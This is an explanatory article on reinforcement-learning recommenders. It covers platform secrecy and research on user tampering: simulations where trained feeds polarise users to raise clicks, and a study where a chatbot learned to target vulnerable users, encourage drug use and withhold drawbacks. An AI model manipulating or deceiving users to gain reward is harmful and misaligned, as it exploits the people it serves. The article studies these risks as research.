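# Can outsiders know whether platforms use reinforcement-learning recommenders?

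## What is a reinforcement-learning recommender, and which parts of a platform's system are secret?

A recommender is the software that chooses and orders the items a platform shows each user, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the next video on YouTube, or the songs in a streaming queue. Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a system to choose actions that earn more reward, over one step or many. Some researchers worry that a recommender trained this way would learn to change its users, because changed users can earn it more reward later. Published statements conflict on whether platforms use such recommenders and whether outsiders can tell. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, wrote that major platforms such as Facebook had "already begun integrating" RL recommenders. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing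 Manipulation from AI Systems*, wrote only that YouTube, Meta and others "seem to be considering" a move to more powerful RL, and added that outside researchers find it difficult or impossible to get access to these systems. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), described the core of the same platforms' feeds as something simpler, a prediction of what each user will engage with. The disagreement comes partly from secrecy and partly from people using the same words to ask different questions.

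### From a whole catalogue to one screen

A large platform has too many items to score each time someone opens the app, so engineers split recommendation into stages. Retrieval, or candidate generation, uses fast, rough methods to cut the catalogue to a short list. Narayanan says this list usually has a few hundred items, while *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports about 1,700 posts for the main feed of X, formerly Twitter. Ranking then scores each item on the short list with a slower, more accurate model. Re-ranking adjusts the order, for instance by spreading out posts from the same person or inserting advertisements.

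Besides speed, another reason to separate retrieval from ranking is that a ranker learns from items that were already fairly relevant, which makes its scores unreliable for the rest of the catalogue. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*. Their work, done mostly at the Russian internet company VK, applies RL to retrieval but not to ranking. Other engineers could use RL in the ranker or in the re-ranking step.

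A platform can also use reinforcement learning (RL) outside the feed. In a 2021 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, the user zdgroff asked *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, and Flodorner replied with a Facebook paper on using deep RL (RL with large neural networks) to adjust notifications. A notification system controls whether someone is interrupted, but not what they see when they open the app. The claim "Facebook uses reinforcement learning" could therefore be true of the notifications and false of the feed.

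### How the learning methods differ

A supervised ranker is a model that engineers train on past behaviour to predict a user's responses to an item, such as a click or a comment. The platform combines those predictions into a single score for each item:

score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(comment) + w₃ · P(share) + …

The model learns the probabilities, and people at the company choose the engagement weights w. According to Narayanan's reconstruction from company descriptions and leaked documents, Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" formula had this form, with a further adjustment for how close the user was to the poster. He thinks companies settled on engagement because it gives feedback on every item, whereas they had no good way to connect one small decision about a feed to its long-term effect. Long-horizon RL is an attempt to make that connection.

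A contextual bandit learns from users' immediate responses to the items it shows them. It picks an item based on the user's context (the device, the time of day, the last few clicks), records the response and shifts towards items that did well, while occasionally trying items whose results are uncertain. It has no model of how its choice affects later steps. Matveev and colleagues explain that a bandit problem has a single step, and that designers assume the context does not depend on the system's earlier actions. Platforms often use bandits for modest tasks. Narayanan mentions them as a way to automate some A/B testing, in which a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results.

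Multi-step RL drops the assumption that the context is independent of earlier choices. Researchers usually write the problem down as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. Kasirzadeh and Evans fill them in for a media feed roughly like this:

- The state *s* is what the system has on record about the user at that moment, for example clicks in each category of content over the last hour, six hours and day.
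- The action *a* is the item, or bundle of items, that the system recommends.
- The reward *r* is a number computed from observable engagement, such as a click or a like.
- The transition function *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.
- The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones.

Training looks for the policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state, with the highest expected discounted return. For a run of *N* steps the return is

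r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ, for t from 0 to N − 1.

In the music recommender of Matveev and colleagues, the state is the listener's history and the action is a track. The reward is 1 for a like plus a tenth of the fraction of the track that the listener heard, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Their training method, REINFORCE, raises the probability of each recommended track in proportion to the discounted reward from that track to the end of the session, so a track also gets credit for what happens after it. The method learns from logs of an older system's recommendations, with a correction for the differences between the old policy and the new one, so it needs no trial and error on live users. They tested it on a public dataset, not in a live service. They say live RL is hard because feedback is sparse, nobody is sure what the reward should be, and a new policy is difficult to judge before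 release.

The horizon is how far into the future rewards count in training. A myopic system trains only on the response to the current recommendation. Bandits and ordinary supervised rankers are myopic. Long-horizon RL credits a recommendation with rewards earned at later steps, including rewards that arise because the user has changed.

A small invented example shows what is at stake. A feed makes three recommendations, and each click earns a reward of 1. Users click item A with probability 0.5, and seeing it leaves them as they were. They click item B with probability 0.3, but seeing it once raises their chance of clicking whatever comes later to 0.7. With γ = 0.9 the expected rewards are:

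| Step | Discount | A every time | B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0.567 |
| Total | | 1.355 | 1.497 |

A supervised ranker compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows A. A bandit does the same once it has tried both items often enough. Its records may well show that people who have seen B click more later, but the bandit credits those clicks to the items on screen at the time. Long-horizon RL credits them to B, so it shows B first.

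This result depends on the number of steps and on γ. With two steps instead of three, A wins, 0.95 to 0.93. With three steps and γ lowered to 0.5, A wins again, 0.875 to 0.825, and B overtakes it only when γ is above about 0.62. A system can therefore be RL in every technical sense and still make the myopic choice. The size of B's effect matters just as much. In the 2021 thread, zdgroff doubted it would be large enough, because changing people is hard and any gain from it would be lost beneath the noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. Another commenter there, reallyeli, suggested a test similar to the example, in which a live system is given a choice between an item that people are likely to click and one that fewer people click but that polarises those who do. reallyeli had no idea whether anyone could run it. An outsider would need the two click rates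 and the later effect on users, and the platform holds those numbers.

### What is public and what is not

Someone who wants to know whether a platform shows A or B, and why, could ask to see several things. Platforms guard some of these more closely than others.

| Layer | What it contains | Usual status |
|---|---|---|
| General design | The stages, the kinds of model, the main signals | Largely public, through papers and talks |
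| Training method | Whether a model learns from single responses or from sequences | Public for some systems as of the date of a paper; seldom confirmed for today's product |
| Reward or objective | Which responses count, and how much | Broad aim often public; exact engagement weights mostly secret |
| Code | The programs that train the models and assemble the feed | Secret, with X the main exception |
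| Trained weights | The numbers a model has learned from data | Secret |
| Data | Records of what users saw and did | Secret, apart from research datasets and supervised access |
| Internal experiments | Measured effects of changes on users | Secret, with a handful of publications |

The upper rows are less secret than talk of "black boxes" suggests. Narayanan found that most major companies discuss their recommenders freely at academic and industry conferences, and he drew much of his account from well-known research papers. He could name the broad aim of most big platforms' recommenders, such as expected watch time at YouTube and a weighted mix of interactions at Facebook and Twitter. He knew less about TikTok, but in *TikTok's Secret Sauce* (2022) he had already argued that TikTok's engineers were unlikely to have made a breakthrough unknown to others, since companies keep up with the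 field by sharing knowledge at conferences such as RecSys.

Since 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has added new duties for platforms. According to Bekavac and Mayer, every platform must describe the main parameters of its recommender in plain language. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, and give vetted researchers non-public data for studying systemic risks. The Act does not mention source code. Platforms typically comply by providing structured documentation, audit reports and access that they negotiate with researchers. X has gone further by publishing much of its code, but *Amusing or addictive?* (Ammon News, 2026) reported in September that social media giants usually keep their code closely guarded.

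A platform can publish more documentation without revealing how it trains its recommender. A plain-language notice might tell users that the feed depends on which videos they finish. That would be true of both a supervised ranker that predicts completion and an RL system rewarded for completions over the next fifty videos. Platforms also keep changing the general design of their recommenders. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors, on Meta's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, that the company was working on merging large language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Outsiders could learn from that remark what kind of system Meta was working on, but not how Meta would train it.

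A component can also be partly visible. Bekavac and Mayer sort the parts of a published recommender into four grades, from most to least visible. In the first, readers can see both the logic and the values it runs with. In the second, they can see the logic, but the company sets the values elsewhere. In the third, they can see only a call to an outside service or model, and in the fourth, only a name. Bekavac and Mayer also repeat a warning from earlier work on algorithmic accountability that outsiders cannot confirm that the code a company discloses is the code it runs.

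Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023) argues that a recommender's data reveals much more than its code, because two models trained on the same data by different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two models trained by the same algorithm on different data. This is convincing for engagement predictors, because the patterns they use come from the data. It applies less well to the choice between myopic and long-horizon training. The two systems in the example above could have identical logs of A and B and still recommend different items, because they add up the rewards differently. For this question, the training method and the reward therefore deserve more attention than Narayanan gives them.

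The internal experiments would be the most useful layer for anyone worried about preference shift, meaning a change, caused by recommendations, in what a user likes or believes. In 2023, Narayanan counted only two published studies by major platform companies on the effects of their algorithms. Occasionally a result becomes public, such as a Facebook experiment he cites in which sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. As this example illustrates, a company can learn about long-run effects on its users, and act on them, without using RL.

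### Why companies keep them secret

Companies give three main reasons: competition, gaming and privacy.

The argument from competition usually takes the legal form of a trade-secret claim. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a business takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The law protects it against theft and breach of confidence, but not against a rival who has the same idea independently or works it out by taking a product apart. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat these two exceptions as essential limits on the harm secrecy does to society. They add that the limits may fail for decision-making software, because a system that one company runs in private can be nearly impossible to reverse engineer.

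Narayanan rejects the competitive argument. He writes that platforms' recommenders are so similar that there is "no competitive risk" in being more open about them. That seems right for the general design but too strong for the data, trained models and engineering methods. He estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. No rival could rebuild such data from a conference paper, and a model trained on it is worth keeping secret. A company whose engineers had made long-horizon RL work unusually well might also prefer not to reveal how they did it.

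Carroll and colleagues write that almost all popular recommenders are proprietary to prevent gaming, in which spammers and others who want attention use the details to push their own posts up. Disclosing engagement weights does carry this risk. If a comment counts for far more than a like, people can gain reach by posting something that starts an argument. Cofone and Strandburg, who write mainly about decisions on people such as loan and job applicants, argue that disclosure invites gaming only when a system relies on an imperfect proxy for what it is meant to measure, and when people can easily change the proxy without improving the real thing. They argue that choices made entirely by the designer, such as the type of model, can't be gamed. If this also holds for feeds, a platform could disclose that it trains its ranker by RL, and with what discount factor, without helping spammers much.

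When Twitter published its code in 2023, Narayanan explained that the company could not release its trained models, or the data needed to train them, without violating its users' privacy. He thinks this limits code transparency on any social media platform. The privacy argument does not apply to disclosing whether the models were trained with RL.

The stated reasons for secrecy are strongest for the lower rows of the table and weak for whether a platform uses reinforcement learning. Companies also have less respectable motives. As Carroll and colleagues observe, a public demonstration that a recommender manipulates people would hurt the company that runs it, which gives companies a reason not to look very hard for manipulation. Cofone and Strandburg argue more generally that claims about gaming and trade secrets can be sincere but can also shield conduct that the public would object to, so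 courts and regulators should not accept them at face value.

### Three questions under one title

"Do platforms use reinforcement-learning recommenders?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether any platform has ever deployed RL, meaning used it to serve real users in the live product rather than in a simulation, an offline test or a limited experiment. A single credible account from a company is enough to show that one has, and companies like to publish their successes, so secrecy is not much of an obstacle. Kasirzadeh and Evans's remark about Facebook is a claim of this kind.

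It is harder to establish whether a named platform uses RL now, because platforms seldom confirm their current training methods. A paper describes a system as it was at the time of writing, and engineers keep changing the system afterwards. For example, Twitter published its engagement weights in 2023, and the file had already changed once by the time Narayanan wrote about it. The answer may also depend on the part of the product, since retrieval, ranking and notifications may all use different methods.

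It is hardest to tell whether that system plans over changes in its users. That depends on the horizon, on what counts as a step and on what earns reward, none of which can be inferred from the word "reinforcement". In the music recommender of Matveev and colleagues, with a discount factor of 0.9 per track, a like ten tracks later counts for about 35% of its value, a like fifty tracks later for about 0.5%, and a like in tomorrow's session for nothing. Such training can reward a good order of songs within an evening, but not a shift in taste that leads to more likes next month. Flodorner had the same difficulty with Facebook's notifications in zdgroff's thread. The engineers had chosen a deep RL method over a bandit, which suggested at least some short-term planning, but their paper analysed the experiments in too little detail to show whether a myopic bandit would have done just as well.

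## Why would a reinforcement-learning recommender have a reason to manipulate its users?

Kasirzadeh and Evans trace the worry about recommenders that take changes in their users into account when planning to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell describes a social media feed designed to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the feed shows. He says the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", not to find out what people like and show it to them. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

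### Russell's argument, premise by premise

| Step in the argument | Does it depend on long-horizon RL? |
|---|---|
| The system maximises clicks | No. A supervised ranker can do this one recommendation at a time |
| Predictable users click more | No. This is a claim about people and content |
| Recommendations can make people more predictable | No. This is also a claim about people |
| So the system learns to change people | Yes, unless something else rewards the system for later clicks |

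Lopsided tastes help a recommender get clicks, but predictability alone does not, since a person who never clicks is perfectly predictable. Suppose one user clicks on politics and on sport with probability 0.5 each, while another clicks on politics with probability 0.9 and on sport with probability 0.1. Their averages are the same, but a feed matched to their tastes can get 0.9 clicks per item from the second user and at most 0.5 from the first. Russell seems to have something like this in mind when he says it is hard to imagine which articles "die-hard centrists" would reliably click on, though he gives no data in that passage. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two other reasons why some tastes might be more valuable to a platform. It may have more content for them, and strong tastes may produce more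 engagement than mild ones.

The training method matters in the last row of the table, because a myopic system gets no credit for later clicks. Such a system may still show increasingly partisan posts because people click on them, and people may become more partisan as a result. In that case, everything in the table except the conclusion would be true.

Russell's original passage does not mention a horizon. His later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* does, saying that these algorithms learn to manipulate people "in pursuit of their long-term objective". He still presents this as a description of ordinary click-maximising feeds, and such a claim about what companies have deployed needs evidence from their systems. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) is more careful, discussing machines in general and saying only that a machine may gradually mould people's preferences to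 make them easier to satisfy, much as propaganda does.

### A causal model of user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans formalized the argument and called it "user tampering". They draw the recommendation problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects and different symbols mark the system's decisions, the state of its environment and its rewards.

The simplest diagram contains only recommendations, the record of clicks, and rewards. To show what it leaves out, Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of them are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable,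 θ, for the interests and opinions that the click record does not capture. They also draw an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later θ, because what people read can change their interests.

A recommendation can now lead to reward by two routes:

- recommendation → click record → reward
- recommendation → user's preferences → later click record → later reward

Designers want the system to earn reward without changing users' preferences. A system that can influence those preferences has a reason to do so only if some change it can achieve would raise its expected reward. In that case, Kasirzadeh and Evans say that the system has an "instrumental goal" to affect preferences. The term describes what would increase reward, and the system need not be aware of it.

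They then define user tampering in two senses:

- **Learnable:** the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences at one or more steps.
- **Exploited:** in at least one state, the learned policy makes a different recommendation from the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations cannot change preferences. In symbols, π(*s*) ≠ π′(*s*) for some state *s*.

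Learnability is a weak criterion because any influence that increases the system's reward meets it, including getting someone interested in jazz. Kasirzadeh and Evans also acknowledge that a system may never learn what is learnable. Exploitation is closer to what worries people, but it is hard to test outside a simulation because even a platform's own engineers cannot retrain their system on users whose tastes the feed doesn't affect.

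Read literally, the definition of exploitation also covers some systems that don't plan ahead. If users change as they use a feed, a myopic system will learn different click rates than if they had stayed the same, so it may recommend different things. It would then meet the definition even though it never gives up a click now to get more later.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also asked whether known remedies for reward tampering would help. In reward tampering, a system interferes with how its own reward is calculated. A feed that changes its users alters how they respond, while the reward calculation stays the same. Several of the remedies work only if the hidden quantity at risk doesn't affect what the system observes. They don't help here because that quantity is the user's tastes, which affect the behavior a recommender learns from. Another remedy is to model a user's tastes once and reward the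 system for the engagement that this model predicts. This removes the reason to change the user, but the model goes out of date, so someone who became interested in politics independently of the feed would still see very little of it.

### What the simulation found

To see whether an RL system would exploit the opportunity, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulated feed. In each session it makes 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward of 1 per click. The five simulated users start with these probabilities of clicking:

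| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, the simulation multiplies that user's probability of clicking on left-wing items by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the probability capped at 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing items in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more polarised.

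They trained the feed by Q-learning, a standard RL method that estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each state. The system's only inputs were how many items it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked. The discount factor γ was 0.999, so a click at the end of the session counted almost as much as one at the start. They used the basic form of Q-learning instead of the deep-learning version because the basic form provably converges on the best policy, so if the system had not tampered, that would have meant tampering did not increase its reward.

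After training, the policy recommended items to each user over 10,000 sessions. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing items, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing items, although these users seldom clicked on them. For the rest of the session it recommended left-wing items, which the users were now more likely to click. Right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right swapped, and centrists mostly got what they already liked. The same phases appeared with four new users who had not been included in training.

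The result depends heavily on the polarisation rule. Suppose the factor is 1.1 for the strong-left user. Showing that user a right-wing item instead of a left-wing one lowers expected clicks by 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.1. It also raises the chance of a click on every later left-wing item from 0.4 to 0.44, so the system makes up the loss after eight of them and gains clicks from the rest. If γ were 0.85, the same move would lose reward however long the session lasted. The simulation therefore shows that Q-learning can find a way to increase reward by polarising people when one exists and the horizon is long enough, but it can't show that one exists for real people. Kasirzadeh and Evans concede that their environment is highly abstract and less informative about how tampering would appear in practice.

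The paper attributes the centrist's treatment to the system recognising that it has no influence over such users. The system had no influence because the rule never applied to centrists. The case is still a useful check, since the system left users alone when it had nothing to gain by changing them.

A comparison with a simpler recommender is harder to interpret. The simpler recommender chose at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the source that had the best click rate so far, and it earned about as much reward as the learned policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes matters worse, because repeated training runs kept arriving at the polarising policy when a less harmful one was nearly as good. A sceptic could reply that polarising people brought in little extra reward even in a world designed to allow it. Neither reading is secure, because about three of the simpler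 recommender's ten random recommendations come from the opposing side, so it also polarises people by accident. A better comparison would use a policy trained on users who cannot change and then tested on users who can.

The simulated users also have no way to resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who know that content influences them and cut back on what they consume. It proves that such users can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions while still benefiting from the platform. This result is also theoretical, but it shows how much the conclusions depend on what a modeller assumes about people.

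### Would changing people pay?

The 2021 forum thread, which zdgroff started in response to Russell's passage, was mainly about how much a recommender would gain by manipulating its users. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but expected noise and users' present tastes to matter more for current systems. zdgroff also distinguished changes in users' preferences from changes in their information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may click on its next ten videos even though their preferences haven't changed.

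The commenter nora replied that Russell's argument requires only that human preferences are malleable and that algorithms are strong enough to detect this, and thought both likely. Ozzie Gooen said that news organisations seem to change what their audiences want, so a recommender that sends people to them would change those people too. zdgroff answered that most of the evidence about the news was anecdotal, and that its effects probably take prolonged exposure. A recommender would have to suggest many videos to achieve that, zdgroff argued, and the clicks on those videos should matter far more to its reward than any later change in the viewer. Gooen found prolonged exposure easy to believe, given how long people spend on YouTube and how often it recommends the same clusters of videos, but acknowledged that this differed from Russell's argument.

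The noise objection is weak for a large platform. By a standard statistical calculation, detecting a rise in click rate from 30% to 31% takes about 33,000 users in each of two groups, and the biggest platforms have billions. Noise is a more serious problem when a recommendation's effect appears months later, after thousands of other recommendations.

The point about present tastes is better, but it proves less than it seems to. Under long-horizon RL, a small gain in later reward can decide between two items that are almost equally clickable. A ranker choosing from hundreds of candidates will face many such near-ties. I expect this to produce a slight, persistent bias in what people see, much milder than the polarising phase in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

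reallyeli raised a different objection, that a simpler explanation fits the same facts. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them, and they become more extreme as a side effect. When reallyeli asked whether the algorithm radicalises people "intentionally", SamClarke replied that intention was beside the point if changing users was a good way to do well in training. reallyeli then dropped the word and put the issue as a hypothetical: if extreme content did not make people more predictable, would training still select a model that shows so much of it? reallyeli guessed that it would, because the content gets clicks in the short term anyway. This is very close to Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation.

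The hypothetical also shows why evidence that users changed is not enough to show that a recommender had a reason to manipulate them. zdgroff proposed an experiment that would expose only one of two groups to a recommender, then put both in the same environment and see whose behaviour was easier to predict. reallyeli pointed out that a difference between the groups would not show whether the system had been rewarded during training for changing users.

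### Shifting users without long-horizon RL

Removing long-horizon RL does not reliably remove the incentive to manipulate users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that improve their results by changing the data they will face, such as by changing who uses a news site or what those people like. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the training method would lead a capable enough system to learn the behaviour, and pursued if the system actually does it. Myopic training, which rewards only immediate results, is meant to keep the incentive from being revealed.

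They devised very simple tests to check whether it does. In one, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a system plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A system that considers only the present reward should therefore defect every time. A system that cooperates gives up reward now for better conditions later, as a recommender would if it changed its users to increase its future reward.

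Ordinary myopic RL, with γ set to 0, defected as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the systems often learned to cooperate. Each learner was still myopic, but those that had improved their environment by cooperating tended to be doing better at selection time, so their behaviour spread.

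Even without this selection, Q-learning with γ at 0 failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time. When a system seldom changes its behaviour, most of its cooperative moves come just after other cooperative moves, when conditions are good, so it credits the current move with the benefit of the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site and used supervised learning to train a small neural network to predict clicks. They assumed that seeing an article increases interest in its topic and that people use the site less when its top article doesn't appeal to them. Population-based training made the network accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The assumptions made some drift inevitable, so the relevant result is the increase in drift, which appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. Rotating the learners between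 environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked well in the simple tests but failed on the news site.

Kasirzadeh and Evans object that these small networks do not represent modern RL recommenders. The objection matters less for the supervised rankers that many platforms use, because a company that runs several versions of a ranker for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement makes a similar selection by hand. If one version happens to change users in profitable ways, the company may keep it because of those changes without knowing that they occurred.

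Carroll and colleagues compared myopic and long-horizon training in a 2022 simulation. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, starting near 130°, and let it drift towards the tastes the user expected the feed to satisfy. Users whose tastes are near 80° or 270° choose less randomly and are therefore easier to engage, so the simulation assumes Russell's premise about predictability. The researchers scored each policy by the engagement it got. They also scored the items users chose against the tastes those users began with and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

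| Policy | Engagement under current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| RL with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

RL got about 31% more engagement than myopic training by moving users to one region of the circle, where they chose things their earlier selves would not have valued. The myopic policy moved users in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the RL policy, which suggests why a company might not adopt it unprompted. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which the incentive to manipulate would affect what RL did, and that not all real settings will be like this.

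*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows that, under weak conditions, a long enough horizon always creates some incentive to influence people, though shortening the horizon can create other incentives to influence them. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob would rate the first experience at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. The loss and gain cancel out over two steps, and over any longer horizon the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories.

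Judging everything by Bob's initial tastes would protect him unless he was already a conspiracy theorist, in which case the system would feed him conspiracies indefinitely. This is another problem with modeling a user's tastes only once. Carroll and colleagues also note that the same mathematics, with a different story around it, can describe influence that most people would welcome. An incentive to change users is therefore not always an incentive to harm them.

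### Tests with more realistic users

The closest test of an RL system on more lifelike users involves chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In therapy-style conversations, some of these users approved when the chatbot encouraged habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to identify them from details of their background and encouraged their habits, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests often found no substantial increase in flattery or toxic language.

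The therapy conversations lasted a single exchange, so the chatbot needed no long horizon to learn to target people. It exploited a weakness they already had. A two-exchange task is closer to user tampering. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. A chatbot can also write whatever message works best on each person, whereas a feed usually must choose among existing posts.

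*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) simulates a recommender's users with language models instead of hand-written rules. Each simulated user has a fixed profile drawn from a real person's history and a second profile that changes as recommendations accumulate. These users are more lifelike than five sets of click probabilities, but their changes in taste still come from a language model's prediction of how a person would react.

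*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on real users. A platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good, and the recommender learned from the resulting change in users' behaviour. After the campaign ended, engagement stayed higher and the mix of content in users' feeds had shifted. People at the platform started the change, and the recommender made it last by adapting to what users did, which requires no planning. The paper suggests that platforms could use such campaigns to discover interests that users already have, so a lasting change in what people click on may not mean that their tastes have changed.

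## Which companies have said that they use reinforcement learning in their recommenders?

Several companies have said that they use reinforcement learning (RL) in their recommenders. Google researchers described an RL component of YouTube's recommender in 2018, and a YouTube spokesman confirmed its use to a newspaper the next year. Researchers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, have reported launching RL in its recommender, and Facebook has used RL to decide which notifications to send. These disclosures differ in how much the RL system controlled and how far into the future it counted rewards, and most are several years old.

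### YouTube's candidate generator

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) gave the fullest account in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. They used REINFORCE, the method that Matveev and colleagues later applied to music, to train one of YouTube's many candidate generators, which nominated videos for the homepage and for the panel beside a playing video. This generator chose from millions of videos. A separate ranking model then scored the nominations from all the generators, so the RL system could not ensure that anyone would see the videos it nominated.

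The model keeps a running summary of each user's activity and gives every video a probability of being recommended. It gets no reward for a video that the user doesn't click. For a clicked video, the reward reflects "different user activities", which the paper does not list, added up over the next 4–10 hours. That window is just long enough to count as long-horizon RL. As with the music recommender, the model would get no reward if a change in taste led to more viewing the next week.

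The model learned from records of what earlier and parallel recommenders had shown. Those records favour whatever the other recommenders already liked. To correct for this, training multiplies each recorded example by a ratio:

(probability that the new model would recommend the video) ÷ (probability that the old recommenders would)

If the old recommenders had a 1% chance of showing a video and the new model has a 3% chance, the example counts three times. The engineers capped this ratio at about 20 so that a few examples with very high ratios wouldn't dominate.

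A full correction would also adjust for every later recommendation in the sequence. Chen and colleagues left that out because multiplying many ratios makes the estimates very unstable. This shortcut affects how strongly training could encourage manipulation, because the rewards credited to a video are those that users produced while the old recommenders were choosing what came next. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated feed polarised people first and then served them partisan items, a plan that works only if the second step follows the first. YouTube's training would give a weaker signal for such a plan, but perhaps still some, since ordinary recommenders also show people more of what they have started clicking on.

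The "top-K" in the title refers to a second correction. YouTube shows several videos at once, so a good video only needs to be somewhere in the set. If the model gives a video probability π and draws K times, the chance that the video appears at least once is

α = 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ.

Training on α instead of π multiplies each update by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. With K = 16, a video with π = 0.05 has a 56% chance of appearing, and its update is 7.4 times the usual size. A video with π = 0.3 is almost certain to appear, so its update shrinks to about 8% of the usual size. Training therefore does little to raise the probability of a video that is already likely to appear, which leaves more probability for other good videos.

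Chen and colleagues tested a series of changes on live traffic:

| Change | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from the 5% of users who got partly random picks | Learning without such data | Viewing time +0.07% |
| Correction for old recommenders' choices | No correction | Videos viewed +0.53%; no significant change in viewing time |
| Top-K correction, K = 16 | The previous correction alone | Viewing time +0.85%; videos viewed −0.16% |
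| K = 1 | K = 16 | Viewing time −0.66% |
| Much looser cap on the ratio | Cap of about 20 | Viewing time −0.52% |

The 0.85% measures one improvement to an RL system that was already live, not the gain from using reinforcement learning, because both models in that comparison were RL models with the same reward. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, adds that the YouTube paper never varies the discount factor and that its simulations assume recommendations leave users unchanged. The YouTube paper therefore can't show whether YouTube gained anything by crediting later rewards.

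Chen and colleagues write in their paper that the partly random policy "has been fully launched", that the top-K version became the production model, and that the system was running stably. This is about the strongest evidence a company paper can give that a large platform has deployed an RL recommender.

### What YouTube said when a reporter asked

Google's researchers described YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender in a paper made public in December 2018, and Minmin Chen, its first author, spoke about the system at an AI conference in February 2019. Kevin Roose, a reporter at The New York Times, found YouTube's executives less open about the effects of its recommendations. He had asked online extremists how they were radicalised, and they kept naming YouTube. In WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube’s ‘rabbit hole’ recommendation algorithm* (2019), he said the executives were "cagey"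 about whether the recommendations drew people in deeper.

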